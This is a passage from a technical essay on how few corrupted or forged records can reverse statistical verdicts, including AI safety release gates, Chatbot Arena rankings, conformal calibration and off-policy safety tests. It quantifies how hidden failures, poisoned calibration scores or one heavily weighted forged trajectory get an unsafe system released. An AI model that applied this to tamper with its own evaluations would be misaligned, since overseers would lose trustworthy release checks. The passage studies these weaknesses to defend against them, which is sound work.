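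Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, replace the search with an approximation. Give every record a weight of 1, and treat removal as setting its weight to 0. For each record, calculate how fast the result would change if its weight changed slightly. This derivative is the record's influence score, ψ. For weights w the result is then approximately

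$$\hat\phi(w)\approx\hat\phi(1)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i-1)\,\psi_i .$$

Because the approximation is a plain sum, the most damaging set to remove is the records with the most extreme scores in the relevant direction. The analyst sorts the scores, removes records from the top until the predicted result crosses the threshold, and reruns the real analysis without them. If the result reverses, the analyst has proved that removing those records is enough to change the verdict. If it doesn't, a reversal may still be possible, because the approximation may have missed a smaller or different set. The method can therefore show that a result is fragile and give an upper limit on the reversal count for deletions, but it can't strictly show that a result is robust.

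One of their examples is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was a loss of $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88, so the trial had found no clear effect. Removing one household turned the estimate into a gain of $0.40. That change of sign means little when the estimate is so close to zero. But removing 15 households, fewer than one in a thousand, gave a statistically significant gain of $7.03.

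Standard errors do not show when a few records could reverse a result, and Broderick and colleagues explain why. Let σ be the noise in the estimate, scaled so that the standard error is σ/√n. Removing the fraction α of records that most shifts the estimate in one direction can move it by about σ times a factor that depends on the distribution of influence scores and is at most √(α(1 − α)). This factor does not shrink as n grows. For α = 1% the limit is about 0.1σ. With 10,000 records the standard error is 0.01σ, so removing 1% of them could move the estimate by up to ten standard errors, or by 2.7 if the influence scores follow a bell curve. A result can thus be many standard errors from zero and still depend on fewer than 1% of its records. Broderick and colleagues found this for some estimated effects of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, in a large trial in Oregon. Other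 results they examined withstood the removal of 5% or even 10%.

A release gate behaves in the same way. With a threshold of 1%, a system with a true harm rate of 1.5% would typically have 1,500 failures in 100,000 records. The exact gate permits about 950, so about 550 flips would release the system. With a million records, it would take about 5,200. The number of flips grows with the dataset, but as a share of the records it falls from 0.55% to 0.52% and approaches 0.5%, the difference between the harm rate and the threshold. Collecting more records therefore protects against a person who can alter a fixed number of them, but not against a grader who misses a fixed share of the harmful answers.

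### Two votes at the top of a ranking

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to rankings of language models. These rankings typically use the Bradley–Terry model, the one behind Arena's scores, in which a language model with score θᵢ beats one with score θⱼ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). To test whether the top model could lose its place, the procedure pairs it with each rival, starting with the closest. For each pair, it calculates how much every vote, including votes on other models, influences the gap between the two scores. It then drops the most influential votes and recalculates the whole ranking. With about 50,000 votes, this takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

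On a public set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, dropping two votes made the top two models swap places. Both models were versions of GPT-4. Dropping three votes changed which models were in the top five. Huang, Shen and colleagues ran the same check on other rankings and, for comparison, on two sports:

| Dataset | Records dropped to change first place | Share of all records |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
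| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The table's figures for AI systems are based on human judgments. Using a language model as the judge did not make rankings consistently more or less sensitive. On Chatbot Arena, nine of 49,938 language-model judgments were enough to change which system ranked first.

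MT-bench, a set of 80 designed questions with expert annotators, was much more robust than the crowdsourced rankings. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the experts and the careful questions explain this, which may be partly right. But MT-bench compares only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, come from different developers, whereas the Arena votes had to distinguish two versions of the same model. Huang, Shen and colleagues also find that sensitivity depends on the gap between scores, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that gap from the effect of vote quality.

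Two deleted votes is also far fewer than the hundreds of forged votes in the simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena. Those simulations used a much larger set of votes and different pairs of models, so the counts are not directly comparable. But part of the difference comes from deleting votes rather than adding them. The two deleted votes were losses by one of the leading models to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In a Bradley–Terry ranking, such an upset lowers the leader's score far more than a loss to a close rival, and only someone who can remove votes can undo it directly.

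### Is it only a p-value in other units?

Critics of the fragility index say it provides no new information. Schröder, Muensterer and Oetzmann von Sochaczewski (2022), in *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it*, call it "no more than a transformed P value". They calculated it for 87 publications on children's surgery and found that it fell as p-values rose, with a rank correlation of −0.71. They add that it penalises small trials whatever the size of the benefit, which is a problem in children's surgery because many of the conditions are rare. They also argue that nearly every trial will look fragile, since researchers usually plan a trial to be just large enough to detect the effect they expect.

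Some of this evidence counts against the objection that the index is simply the p-value transformed. Schröder and colleagues found that trials with an index of 1 had p-values from 0.003 to 0.039. They present this as a defect because the index groups together results of very different strength, which is a fair complaint. Walsh and colleagues invented two trials with the same p-value but indices of 1 and 9. It would be more accurate to object that the index depends on the p-value and the number of patients and events, all of which the reader already has.

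This version is entirely correct for the exact binomial gate. Once n, τ and δ are fixed, the number of failures determines both the p-value and the reversal count, so the count adds no evidence about the system. Requiring a higher count only makes the ordinary test stricter, as Alexander and colleagues observe about the fragility index. If a release decision at the 1% gate had to withstand any single flip, a developer with no failures would need 473 records instead of 299. The error level on genuine records would fall from 5% to 0.9%, and setting that lower error level from the start would give the same gate.

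The best reply is the one Alexander and colleagues give, that the index supplements the p-value with a figure readers can interpret in numbers of individuals. This argument is stronger for corrupted records than for clinical trials. A p-value gives the probability of a result under honest sampling, so a reader who knows that a contractor graded 60 of the records cannot compare that number with 0.049, but can compare it with a reversal count of one. The objection is also much weaker when records have unequal influence. In the rankings and regressions above, readers could not have learned from the standard error or the sample size that two votes or 15 households were decisive.

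### Could be wrong and is wrong

A small reversal count shows that a few corrupted records could have produced the verdict, but not whether they did. In the basketball data, dropping 17 of 109,892 games changes which team comes first because the two best teams were close. No one infers from this that the league recorded 17 games incorrectly.

A result with a low fragility index can still be right, though some are later contradicted. LIMIT-2, a trial of intravenous magnesium after suspected heart attacks, randomised 2,316 patients and found 24% fewer deaths, with a p-value of 0.04 and a fragility index of 1. Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit. Walsh and colleagues suggest that doctors who had known the index might have hesitated to act on the LIMIT-2 result. Schröder and colleagues cite a trial of surgery before birth for a hernia of the diaphragm, where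 the risk of death was ten times as high under conventional treatment. The index was only 3 because the trial was small, as few babies have the condition, and they regard the surgery as highly effective.

With release gates, the reversal count is often low because of the gate's design. A developer who collects the minimum of 299 records can get a release only if none of them is a failure. Changing one record to a failure then reverses the verdict, so every such release has a reversal count of one, even if it was fully deserved.

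The count also assumes the worst possible choice of records. Alexander and colleagues propose a "stochastic" fragility index, which is the smallest number of records for which more than half of all possible picks of that size could reverse the result. For the 300-record gate with one failure, a pick can turn the hold into a release only if it contains the harmful record, so the index is 151 instead of one. For a gate with 300 clean records, any record will do, so the index stays at one. An attacker who can read the grades needs only one flip in either case, while random errors seriously threaten only the release.

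If changing only a few records would reverse a verdict, there are at least fewer records to check. Huang, Shen and colleagues had a language model review the two votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena, and it classified both as untypical of what users would prefer. But an untypical vote can be sincere, and if the platform removed a sincere vote for being untypical, it would itself be deleting a genuine record after seeing it.

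Selective rechecking can bias a release gate in the same way. If the system fails by one record, the developer has every reason to recheck that record and may find that the grader was too strict, while the 299 records marked "safe" go unexamined. Suppose the grader called one safe answer harmful and one harmful answer safe. The system truly has one failure in 300 and should be held, but if the developer rechecks only the recorded failure, the first mistake is corrected, the second remains and the system passes. To avoid this, the evaluator has to recheck the records marked safe as well, or at least a random sample of them, with the same care and without knowing the original grades.

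## How corrupted records raise the chance of a false release

Reversal counts also determine how much corruption weakens a gate's guarantee. Suppose an attacker can change up to k records. The gate then releases an unsafe system if the uncorrupted records would have passed, or if they would have failed with a reversal count of k or less. Corruption therefore raises the chance of a false release by the probability that the uncorrupted records lead to a hold that k or fewer changes could reverse.

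For the gate with 300 records and a 1% threshold, which permits no failures, this is easy to calculate. An attacker who can read the grades and overwrite k harmful ones with "safe" gets a release whenever the honest process produced at most k failures. For a system exactly at the limit, the probability of this is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{300}{i}\,0.01^{i}\,0.99^{300-i}$$

| Failures the attacker can hide | Chance of release at a 1% harm rate | Harm rate at which the chance is 5% |
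|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 1.57% |
| 2 | 42.2% | 2.08% |
| 3 | 64.7% | 2.56% |

An attacker who can hide three failures, or 1% of the records, gets a system at the limit released about two times in three. A system clearly over the limit, with a 2% harm rate, passes 0.2% of the time when the records are uncorrupted and 15% of the time when the attacker can hide three failures.

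The last column shows the lowest failure rate that the gate can still rule out at the 5% error level. With three hidden failures, that rate is 2.56% instead of 1%. An evaluator who suspects that much corruption and can't repeat the test could at least report the higher rate.

### The square-root rule

For larger datasets it helps to measure corruption in standard errors. Suppose a developer will replace a model only if the new one loses fewer than half of its comparisons with the old one. A failure is then a lost comparison, and τ is 50%. If the new model is really no better, its number of losses in n comparisons varies around nτ with a standard deviation of √(nτ(1 − τ)). At δ = 5%, the gate permits a number of losses about 1.645 standard deviations below that average. Each loss the attacker hides lets the model pass with one more genuine loss, so

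$$\Pr(\text{false release})\approx\Phi\!\left(-1.645+\frac{k}{\sqrt{n\tau(1-\tau)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Hiding √(nτ(1 − τ)) failures moves the test by one standard error. Since τ is fixed, this number grows with the square root of n.

With 10,000 comparisons, the standard deviation of the number of losses is 50, and the exact gate permits 4,917 losses. Hiding 50 losses raises the chance of a false release from 5% to about 26%. Hiding 82, or 0.82% of the records, raises it to 49.6%, because the model then passes with up to 4,999 actual losses. With a million comparisons, the same effect requires hiding about 822 losses, which is ten times as many but only 0.08% of the records. A smaller share is enough because more data makes the test sensitive to smaller differences, including those an attacker creates.

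Even fewer corrupted records can change the verdict when the harm is rare, because the number of failures varies less. With 10,000 records and a 1% threshold, the standard deviation of the number of failures is just under 10, and hiding about 16 failures is enough to give a system at the threshold an even chance of passing.

The previous calculations of reversal counts seemed to give a more comforting answer, with 550 flips in 100,000 records for a system at 1.5%. Both are right. A system with a true failure rate p above the threshold produces about n(p − τ) more failures than one at the limit, and the attacker has to hide these as well. To get an even chance of release, the total is roughly

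$$k\approx n(p-\tau)+1.645\sqrt{n\tau(1-\tau)}$$

The first term is larger for a clearly unsafe system, and the second is larger for one near the limit. In the example with 10,000 comparisons, a model that loses 52% of the time needs about 282 hidden losses to pass, instead of 82.

The jump from 5% to 50% can therefore make the corruption look more serious than it is. The gate with 82 hidden losses still stops 95% of the models that lose 50.8% of their comparisons, and those models are barely worse than ones that lose 50%. The effect on the 300-record gate is much more serious, because three hidden failures raise the lowest harm rate it reliably stops to more than two and a half times the intended one.

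### Counting failures nobody saw

If an evaluator can put a limit on the number of hidden failures, there is a simple repair, which is to add that number to the failures in the file. Let c(n) be the number of failures that the exact gate permits in n honest records. The corrected gate releases the system only if

$$x+k\le c(n)$$

where x is the number of recorded failures. The proof takes one line. An attacker who hides at most k failures leaves a true count X of at most x + k, so a release requires X ≤ c(n), and for an unsafe system that has probability at most δ. Nothing in this argument depends on what the attacker knows or when they act. A smaller correction wouldn't work, since an attacker who always hides k failures when there are k to hide would then exceed the permitted error level in some cases.

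With 300 records and a 1% threshold, c(n) is zero, so the corrected gate can never release anything, even for k = 1. The evaluator needs more records:

| Hidden failures allowed for (k) | Clean records needed | Chance that a system with a 0.1% harm rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74.1% |
| 1 | 473 | 62.3% |
| 2 | 628 | 53.3% |
| 3 | 773 | 46.1% |

Nuclear engineers use the same sample sizes for a different purpose. They run a simulation many times with random inputs to find a value that they can be 95% sure exceeds 99% of possible outcomes. Wilks' formula gives the number of runs they need if they use the largest result, the second largest and so on. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) lists 299, 473, 628 and 773 runs for the largest, second, third and fourth largest results, respectively. The calculation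 is the same because the engineers need the chance of seeing at most k runs in the top 1% to be below 5%. They need far fewer runs if the value only has to exceed 95% of outcomes. *Estimation of a quantile by Wilks' method*, in the manual for the OpenTURNS statistics library, gives 59 for the largest result and 93 for the second largest.

If no one has tampered with the records, the correction lowers the pass rate of a system with a 0.1% harm rate from 74% to 46%. Most of this drop comes from choosing the smallest possible dataset. At 913 records, the exact gate permits four failures, so a gate that allows for three hidden ones can accept one recorded failure. The same system then passes 77% of the time, slightly more often than in the original test. The developer can therefore avoid more false holds by collecting about three times as many records as in the original test.

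The tradeoff is that the gate becomes very strict on uncorrupted data, where a system at the 1% limit has a 0.04% chance of producing 773 clean records.

The number of extra records needed to correct for corruption depends on how the file may have been altered. If someone may have deleted up to k failures, the original dataset had up to k more records, and the requirement becomes x + k ≤ c(n + k). With no recorded failures and k = 3, this takes 770 records, almost as many as for flips. If the attacker can only insert forged safe records, the evaluator can subtract k from the record count and require x ≤ c(n − k), which takes 302. Protecting against three forged records therefore takes only three extra records, compared with 474 for three flips. An evaluator who can rule out changes to genuine records, including deletions, avoids nearly all of the extra testing. A log that only allows additions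 is one way to do this.

The same correction works for graded severity scores between 0 and 1. One overwritten score can lower the average by at most 1/n, so the evaluator adds k/n to Hoeffding's bound:

$$\bar{x}+\frac{k}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\le\tau$$

If the scores carry importance weights, evaluators often clip the largest weights before using such a bound. If they check the test repeatedly as records arrive, it needs a different correction because the bound must hold at every check.

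A gate can't be corrected for false releases and false holds at once. In the test with 1,000 records and a 10% threshold, the exact gate permits 84 failures. If up to ten grades may be wrong in either direction, 74 or fewer recorded failures justify a release, and 95 or more justify a hold. Between 75 and 94, correct grades could have led to either verdict. The corrected gate holds every system in this range, so a system with a 7% harm rate passes about 72% of the time instead of 96%. Treating the range as "undecided" and collecting fresh records would make more sense than treating it as evidence of harm.

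### A number of records or a fraction of the population

Robust statistics usually describes corruption by a fraction instead of a number. In the model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, each record comes from the honest distribution P with probability 1 − η and from some other distribution Q with probability η. (Many papers write ε for this fraction.) The records then follow the mixture

$$(1-\eta)P+\eta Q$$

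and a robust method has to work for every Q.

In the 300-record gate, η = 1% contaminates three records on average, the same number as in the worst row of the tables. Contamination helps an unsafe system most when it marks every contaminated record "safe", which lowers the apparent harm rate from 1% to 0.99%. This raises the chance of a false release only from 4.9% to 5.1%, compared with 64.7% when an attacker chooses which three records to overwrite.

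The gap arises because Huber contamination selects records without regard to their honest outcomes, so on average 99% of the records it replaces were already safe. Fixing the number of corrupted records doesn't change this. Overwriting exactly three records chosen at random also gives a 5.1% chance of a false release, because the other 297 must all be safe. For a related problem, Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, compare Huber's random number of replacements with a fixed number of randomly selected ones. They find that fixing the number removes only the extra variation from the random number and leaves the terms due to contamination unchanged.

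That variation still matters when an evaluator converts the fraction of corrupt records into a budget. If each of 300 records has a 1% chance of being corrupt, there is a 35% chance that more than three are. The evaluator needs a budget of eight to be 99% sure of covering them all.

Correcting for Huber contamination takes few extra records, for the same reason that the damage is small. The evaluator lowers the threshold from τ to τ(1 − η), so a contaminated fraction of 1% requires 302 clean records. This calculation is right for random logging errors, but using it would be a serious mistake when the people who write the grades have an interest in the result.

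Khosravi and Huo prove that, in a test of whether one model beats another, a limit on the rate of corruption can't describe a burst of forged records. To allow for a single record that is certain to be a forged win, a limit on corruption at each step must be at least one half. Every pattern of results is then possible under the null hypothesis, so no valid test can do better than chance.

#### How much contamination a test can take

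Robust statisticians often summarise a method by its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can make its result meaningless. A single number is not enough for a test, because someone may want to cause a false rejection or prevent a true one, and because a test can go wrong long before its result becomes meaningless. In 1990 He, Simpson and Portnoy proposed using two functions instead. The level breakdown function gives how much contamination it takes to make data from the null hypothesis look like data from a particular alternative, and the power breakdown function gives how much it takes to do the reverse.

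For a release gate, the null hypothesis is an unsafe system, so take one exactly at the threshold and ask how much Huber contamination would make its harm rate look like some lower rate p. The most helpful contamination consists entirely of safe records, so the apparent rate is (1 − η)τ. To block a safe system with rate p, the contamination should consist of harmful records, which gives an apparent rate of (1 − η)p + η. Solving for η in each case gives

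$$\eta_{\text{level}}(p)=1-\frac{p}{\tau},\qquad \eta_{\text{power}}(p)=\frac{\tau-p}{1-p}$$

With τ = 1%, blind contamination must affect 90% of the records to make a system at the limit look like one with a 0.1% harm rate, but only 0.9% to make the 0.1% system look unsafe. When a gate tests for rare harms, blind contamination can therefore easily block a safe system but is extremely hard to use to get an unsafe one released. An attacker who picks which records to corrupt can make either change by flipping 0.9% of all records.

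*Bounded influence and high breakdown point testing procedures in linear models* (1994) reports a similar imbalance for a standard regression test, which has a high breakdown point for its error level but not for its power. So a claim that a test "withstands 40% contamination" means little unless we know whether it applies to the test's error level, its power, or both.

He (1991) examined the slope of these functions, which measures how much contamination it takes to shift a result a short distance. Regression estimates that depend only on residuals, the gaps between predicted and observed values, have a slope of zero, even those with a breakdown point of one half. A tiny fraction of bad data can move such an estimate disproportionately far, even though it can stay within limits when nearly half the data are bad. The slope is usually more useful than the breakdown point for a release decision,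 because a result near the threshold crosses it long before the estimate breaks down.

The breakdown functions ignore sampling error, so they describe a test with unlimited data. The square-root rule applies when sampling error and contamination both matter. If the contaminated fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of records n grows, its effect stays the same number of standard errors. Statisticians call this setting a "shrinking neighbourhood", and the slopes of the breakdown functions determine the size of the effect.

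Some tests don't follow the rule because a single record can have unlimited influence on the result. *Robust M-Tests* (Peracchi, 1991) shows that, for a broad class of tests, slight changes in the data's distribution can have arbitrarily large effects on the error level and power when influence is unlimited. Pass/fail grading avoids this problem because no record can count for more than one failure.

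There is also a limit that no test can overcome. *On robustness and local differential privacy* (2022) shows that more data can eventually distinguish two distributions under contamination only if

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)>\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For pass/fail records it is just the difference between the harm rates. A 1% system and a 0.1% system differ by 0.9 percentage points, so once contamination exceeds 0.89%, they can produce identical data. An evaluator can still keep false releases rare, but only by also holding back the safe system, however many records there are.

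### Poisoned calibration

Conformal prediction uses held-out records in a different way. Instead of testing whether a system is safe, it attaches a set of possible answers to each prediction, such as three candidate diagnoses, and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability. Call the permitted miss rate β. The method gives each of n calibration records a score that is high when the true answer looked implausible to the model. It then sorts the scores and takes as its cutoff the one with rank

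$$r=\lceil (n+1)(1-\beta)\rceil$$

counting from the lowest. For a new case, the set contains every answer that scores no higher than the cutoff. If all records come from the same source, the new case's true score is equally likely to land in any of n + 1 places, so it falls at or below the cutoff with probability at least r/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − β.

Overwriting high scores with low ones lowers the cutoff and makes the prediction sets too small. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) calls this an efficiency attack, because the sets look more precise than they are. The opposite attack inflates the scores until the sets include almost everything, which makes them valid but useless.

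With k overwritten scores, the observed cutoff is no lower than the genuine score of rank r − k, so the chance of including the right answer falls by at most k/(n + 1). The repair moves the cutoff up by k places:

$$r_k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\beta)\rceil+k$$

At least r of the scores up to this rank are genuine, so the new cutoff is at least as high as the one uncorrupted data would give. With 1,000 records and β = 10%, r is 901. Ten corrupted records could lower the coverage, the chance of including the right answer, to 89.0%. Moving the cutoff to rank 911 restores the 90% guarantee, and coverage is 91.0% if no records are corrupted.

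Strict guarantees again need more data. With 300 records and β = 1%, the rank is 298, so correcting for three changes would raise it to 301, but there are only 300 scores. The calibration set needs (k + 1)/β − 1 records when this is a whole number, which is 99 for k = 0 and 399 for k = 3. The release gate needs more, 299 and 773, because the conformal guarantee is weaker. It limits the average miss rate over many possible calibration sets, whereas the gate has to be right about one system with 95% confidence.

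This may also make the damage look milder than it is. Changing three of 300 records can raise the miss rate from 1% to 2%. That is a much smaller increase than the release gate's jump from 5% to 65%, but it doubles the number of cases in which the right answer is missing for the user.

Shifting the rank assumes that a corrupted score can take any value. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) get a less cautious cutoff when the attacker's options are limited. For instance, if the attacker can only change labels, a corrupted record must have the score of one of the other labels. They find the most cautious cutoff among all datasets that differ from the observed one by at most k such changes, and prove that it keeps the original guarantee.

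Huber contamination does much less harm here too. According to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), it raises the limit on the miss rate from β to β/(1 − η), which is 1.01% when β and η are both 1%. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) points out that the original guarantee still holds for new cases drawn from the contaminated mixture, but users want it for clean cases.

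The size of the sets can change more than the coverage does. For prediction intervals, Zhang and colleagues bound the error in length that comes from calibration by a quantity proportional to

$$\frac{n^{-1/2}+\eta}{(1-\eta)\,r_0}$$

where r₀ is a lower limit on the density of honest scores around the cutoff. Sampling contributes the 1/√n and contamination the η, so contamination begins to dominate once it affects more than about √n of the n records. They also prove that, in a simple model, no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. This supports the square-root rule outside pass/fail testing.

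Random errors can be corrected better than malicious ones. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) notes that worst-case bounds leave a gap in coverage however large the sample, and gets tighter guarantees by assuming that label errors are random. That assumption is reasonable when annotators make mistakes because they are tired, but less reasonable when someone pays them to mislabel records. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) extends the problem to predictors that keep adjusting their prediction sets as wrong feedback comes in.

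### Medians and votes over blocks

As another defence, the evaluator can divide the n records at random into B blocks of equal size, average each block, and use the median of those averages. A corrupted record, however extreme its value, changes only the average of its own block, so k corrupted records can change at most k of the B averages.

Let σ be the standard deviation of a genuine record. By Chebyshev's inequality, a block's honest average lies more than two of its standard errors from the true mean μ with probability at most one quarter. The median can be that far off only if at least half the blocks are, and the attacker supplies k of them. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

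$$\Pr\!\left(|\text{median}-\mu|>2\sigma\sqrt{B/n}\right)\le\exp\!\left(-2B\left(\tfrac14-\tfrac{k}{B}\right)^{2}\right)$$

for k below B/4. An error level of 5% takes 24 blocks without corruption and 45 with three corrupted records, which widens the margin by 37%. This is a good bargain for quantities that can have huge outliers, such as costs or importance-weighted results.

Taking the median across blocks is useless for rare harms. With 300 records in 24 blocks, about 88% of blocks contain no failure if the harm rate is 1%, and 78% contain none if it is 2%. The median is almost certainly zero at both rates, and the margin is 5.6 percentage points. Counting failures across the whole dataset and adding k works much better.

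Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, apply the same idea to conformal prediction with votes in place of a median. They assign each calibration record to a block using a number computed from its content, so that inserting or deleting one record doesn't move the others. Each block produces its own prediction set, and the final set contains the answers that enough blocks include. If v blocks vote for an answer and more than t votes are required, k changes can't remove it as long as

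$$v-k>t$$

This also requires every block to keep enough records to be calibrated. The guarantee protects individual predictions, whereas a rank shift preserves the average coverage but allows particular sets to change.

In the main experiment, Scholten and Günnemann calibrated an image classifier on 1,000 pictures in 22 blocks, with a 90% coverage target. With four poisoned records, more than 93% of the prediction sets could not have lost an answer, whatever the attacker did. With 15, more than 87% could not have gained one. The difference arises because the voting rule includes an answer only if at least 18 of the 22 blocks vote for it. An attacker must therefore change five votes to remove a unanimous answer, but 18 to add an answer that has none. The rule comes from a binomial distribution, which treats the votes as independent even though they all concern the same picture. The measured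 coverage of 90.2% suggests that this assumption did little harm here.

Records can also be grouped into blocks by the person or machine that produced them. *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (Dubey, Guha and Huo, 2026) studies 16 separate sources that score answers, up to two of which may report false scores. The method considers all 137 groups of sources that could be the honest ones and keeps every answer that at least one of these groups supports. If sources fail at random, the guarantee weakens by the probability that more than two fail. The guarantee doesn't cover poisoned calibration questions, which would distort the honest sources' scores too.

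The corresponding rule for a release gate is to pass a system only if every possible honest group of graders would have passed it. Suppose five annotators each grade 75 randomly assigned answers, and one of them may hide every failure they see. If the gate requires no recorded failures in all 375 answers, a system at the 1% failure limit passes with probability at most 4.9%, because the other four annotators have graded 300 answers honestly. If up to 75 failures could be hidden anywhere in the file, similar protection would require about 9,100 records. Random assignment reduces the number needed because a dishonest annotator can't choose which answers to receive. This advantage shrinks if someone can read all the grades before deciding whom to bribe, which raises the chance of a false release to 15%.

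### Adding noise to the verdict

Differential privacy offers a more general bound. Computer scientists developed it to publish statistics without revealing whether any one person is in the data. A randomised procedure satisfies it with parameter ε if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Changing k records one after another multiplies it by at most e^(kε), so if P₀ is the chance of releasing an unsafe system on honest records,

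$$\Pr(\text{false release after } k \text{ changes})\le e^{k\varepsilon}P_0$$

This holds for any kind of test, even against an attacker who has read the whole file, if the attacker can't see or influence the random noise. To keep the total at 5% with k = 3 and ε = 0.5, the evaluator sets P₀ to 1.1%.

A related definition limits the difference between probabilities instead of their ratio. If changing one record shifts the probability of any outcome by at most γ, then changing k records shifts it by at most kγ. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) uses this to show that a private test that is right 99% of the time is still right at least 89% of the time after 1/(10γ) records are changed.

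*Differentially Private Permutation Tests* (2023) proposes a method for tests that compare a result with what random reshuffling of the data would produce. Adding noise directly to the result and the cutoff would break the symmetry that the error level depends on. The proposed method avoids this and keeps the error level exact for any sample size.

Noise is not worth adding to a plain count of failures. One way to make the count private is to add a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. With 773 records, three possible changes and ε = 0.8 (close to the best choice here), a system with a 0.1% harm rate passes 21% of the time, compared with 46% if the evaluator instead adds three to the count. Even when the records contain no failures, the noisy test releases the system only about one time in three.

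The approach is more attractive for complicated tests, where it is hard to work out how much one record affects the result, or when the evaluator needs to protect the records' privacy anyway. But the evaluator must draw the noise only once. If a developer with a clean file could ask for three draws and keep the best, the chance of release would rise from 32% to 69%, and extra draws would also raise an unsafe system's chance of release.

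## Safety tests that weight records unequally

In a pass/fail gate, a corrupted record counts for at most one failure, but the safety tests that Ozisik and Thomas study have no such limit. These tests use records from the policy already in use to estimate how well a new policy would do, so the evaluator multiplies each record by an importance weight. A record with a weight of 1,000 counts as much as 1,000 records with a weight of one. A forger can pick a record with an enormous weight. With one common way of averaging, a single forged record among 1,501 got a worse policy released.

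### Estimating a policy that nobody has run

Suppose a clinic randomly gives treatment A to 80% of its patients and treatment B to the other 20%. A new policy would give A to 20% and B to 80%. Treatment A works for 70% of patients and B for 60%, so the old policy succeeds 68% of the time and the new one would succeed 62%. The safety test should reject the new policy, but the evaluator doesn't know these success rates and has only the old policy's records.

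Off-policy evaluation means estimating one policy's performance from another policy's records. The evaluator weights each record by the probability of its action under the new policy, divided by the probability of that action under the old one. Records of treatment A get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and records of treatment B get 0.8/0.2 = 4. A typical set of 100 records has 80 patients on A, with 56 successes, and 20 on B, with 12 successes. The weighted average is

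$$\frac{56\times 0.25+12\times 4}{100}=0.62,$$

which is the new policy's true success rate, although the plain average of the same records is 0.68. The method works because the old policy's probabilities cancel:

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\,g(a)=\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a)\,g(a)$$

Here g(a) is the average outcome of action a. The old policy must sometimes take each action that the new policy might take, because otherwise some actions would have no records to reweight.

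Test sets for AI systems can need the same weights. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) treats sampling some groups of cases more often than others as a special case of off-policy evaluation. If medical questions make up 30% of real use but only 3% of the test set, each medical question gets a weight of 10, and a wrong grade on it counts ten times as much as one on a question with a weight of 1.

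Weights can become much larger when a policy makes several decisions in a row. A record is then a trajectory, the sequence of situations, actions and rewards in one episode, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all its decisions. If the clinic makes ten such decisions per patient, a trajectory with treatment B every time has a weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million. The most common kind of trajectory under the old policy has eight As and two Bs, and its weight is about 1/4,096. The average weight is still one, because a few huge weights balance many tiny ones. The old policy chooses B all ten times in only about one in ten million trajectories. A forger can add such a trajectory even though an uncorrupted dataset of 1,500 would almost certainly not contain one.

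### Two ways to average

Let wᵢ be the weight of record i and gᵢ its return, the total reward in the trajectory scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary importance sampling divides the weighted returns by the number of records, while weighted importance sampling divides them by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat J_{\text{ord}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i g_i\qquad\qquad \hat J_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i g_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

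Since both methods use weights, "normalised" is a clearer name for the second.

The ordinary estimate is right on average, but it can be far off in any one dataset and can even exceed 1. The normalised estimate always stays between the lowest and highest return, but it is biased. With a single record, it equals that record's return whatever the weight, so on average it gives the old policy's performance. The bias disappears as records accumulate. Ozisik and Thomas say that safety tests are more likely to use normalised weights because they need less data and work better in practice.

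The safety test subtracts a Hoeffding margin from the estimate and releases the new policy if the resulting lower bound L is at least the old policy's performance, J_old. With ordinary weighting, a single term can be as large as the largest possible weight, w_max, so the margin is

$$w_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,500 records and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.0316 times w_max. In the clinic with one decision, it is 0.126, which is wide but usable. With ten decisions, it is about 33,000, even though no policy can score above 1. Once w_max is much above 32, even a perfect policy would normally fail.

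With normalised weights, Ozisik and Thomas use a margin of 0.0316 whatever the weights are. This doesn't give a proven error level, because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent terms and these all share a denominator. The margin is also the right size for 1,500 equally weighted records, but a few heavy records may determine the whole estimate. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper saw problems with applying Hoeffding's inequality to either kind of average. Ozisik and Thomas replied that they assume bounded weights for the ordinary kind, and that they created a separate definition for the normalised kind because that kind of average works so well in practice.

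### The security constant

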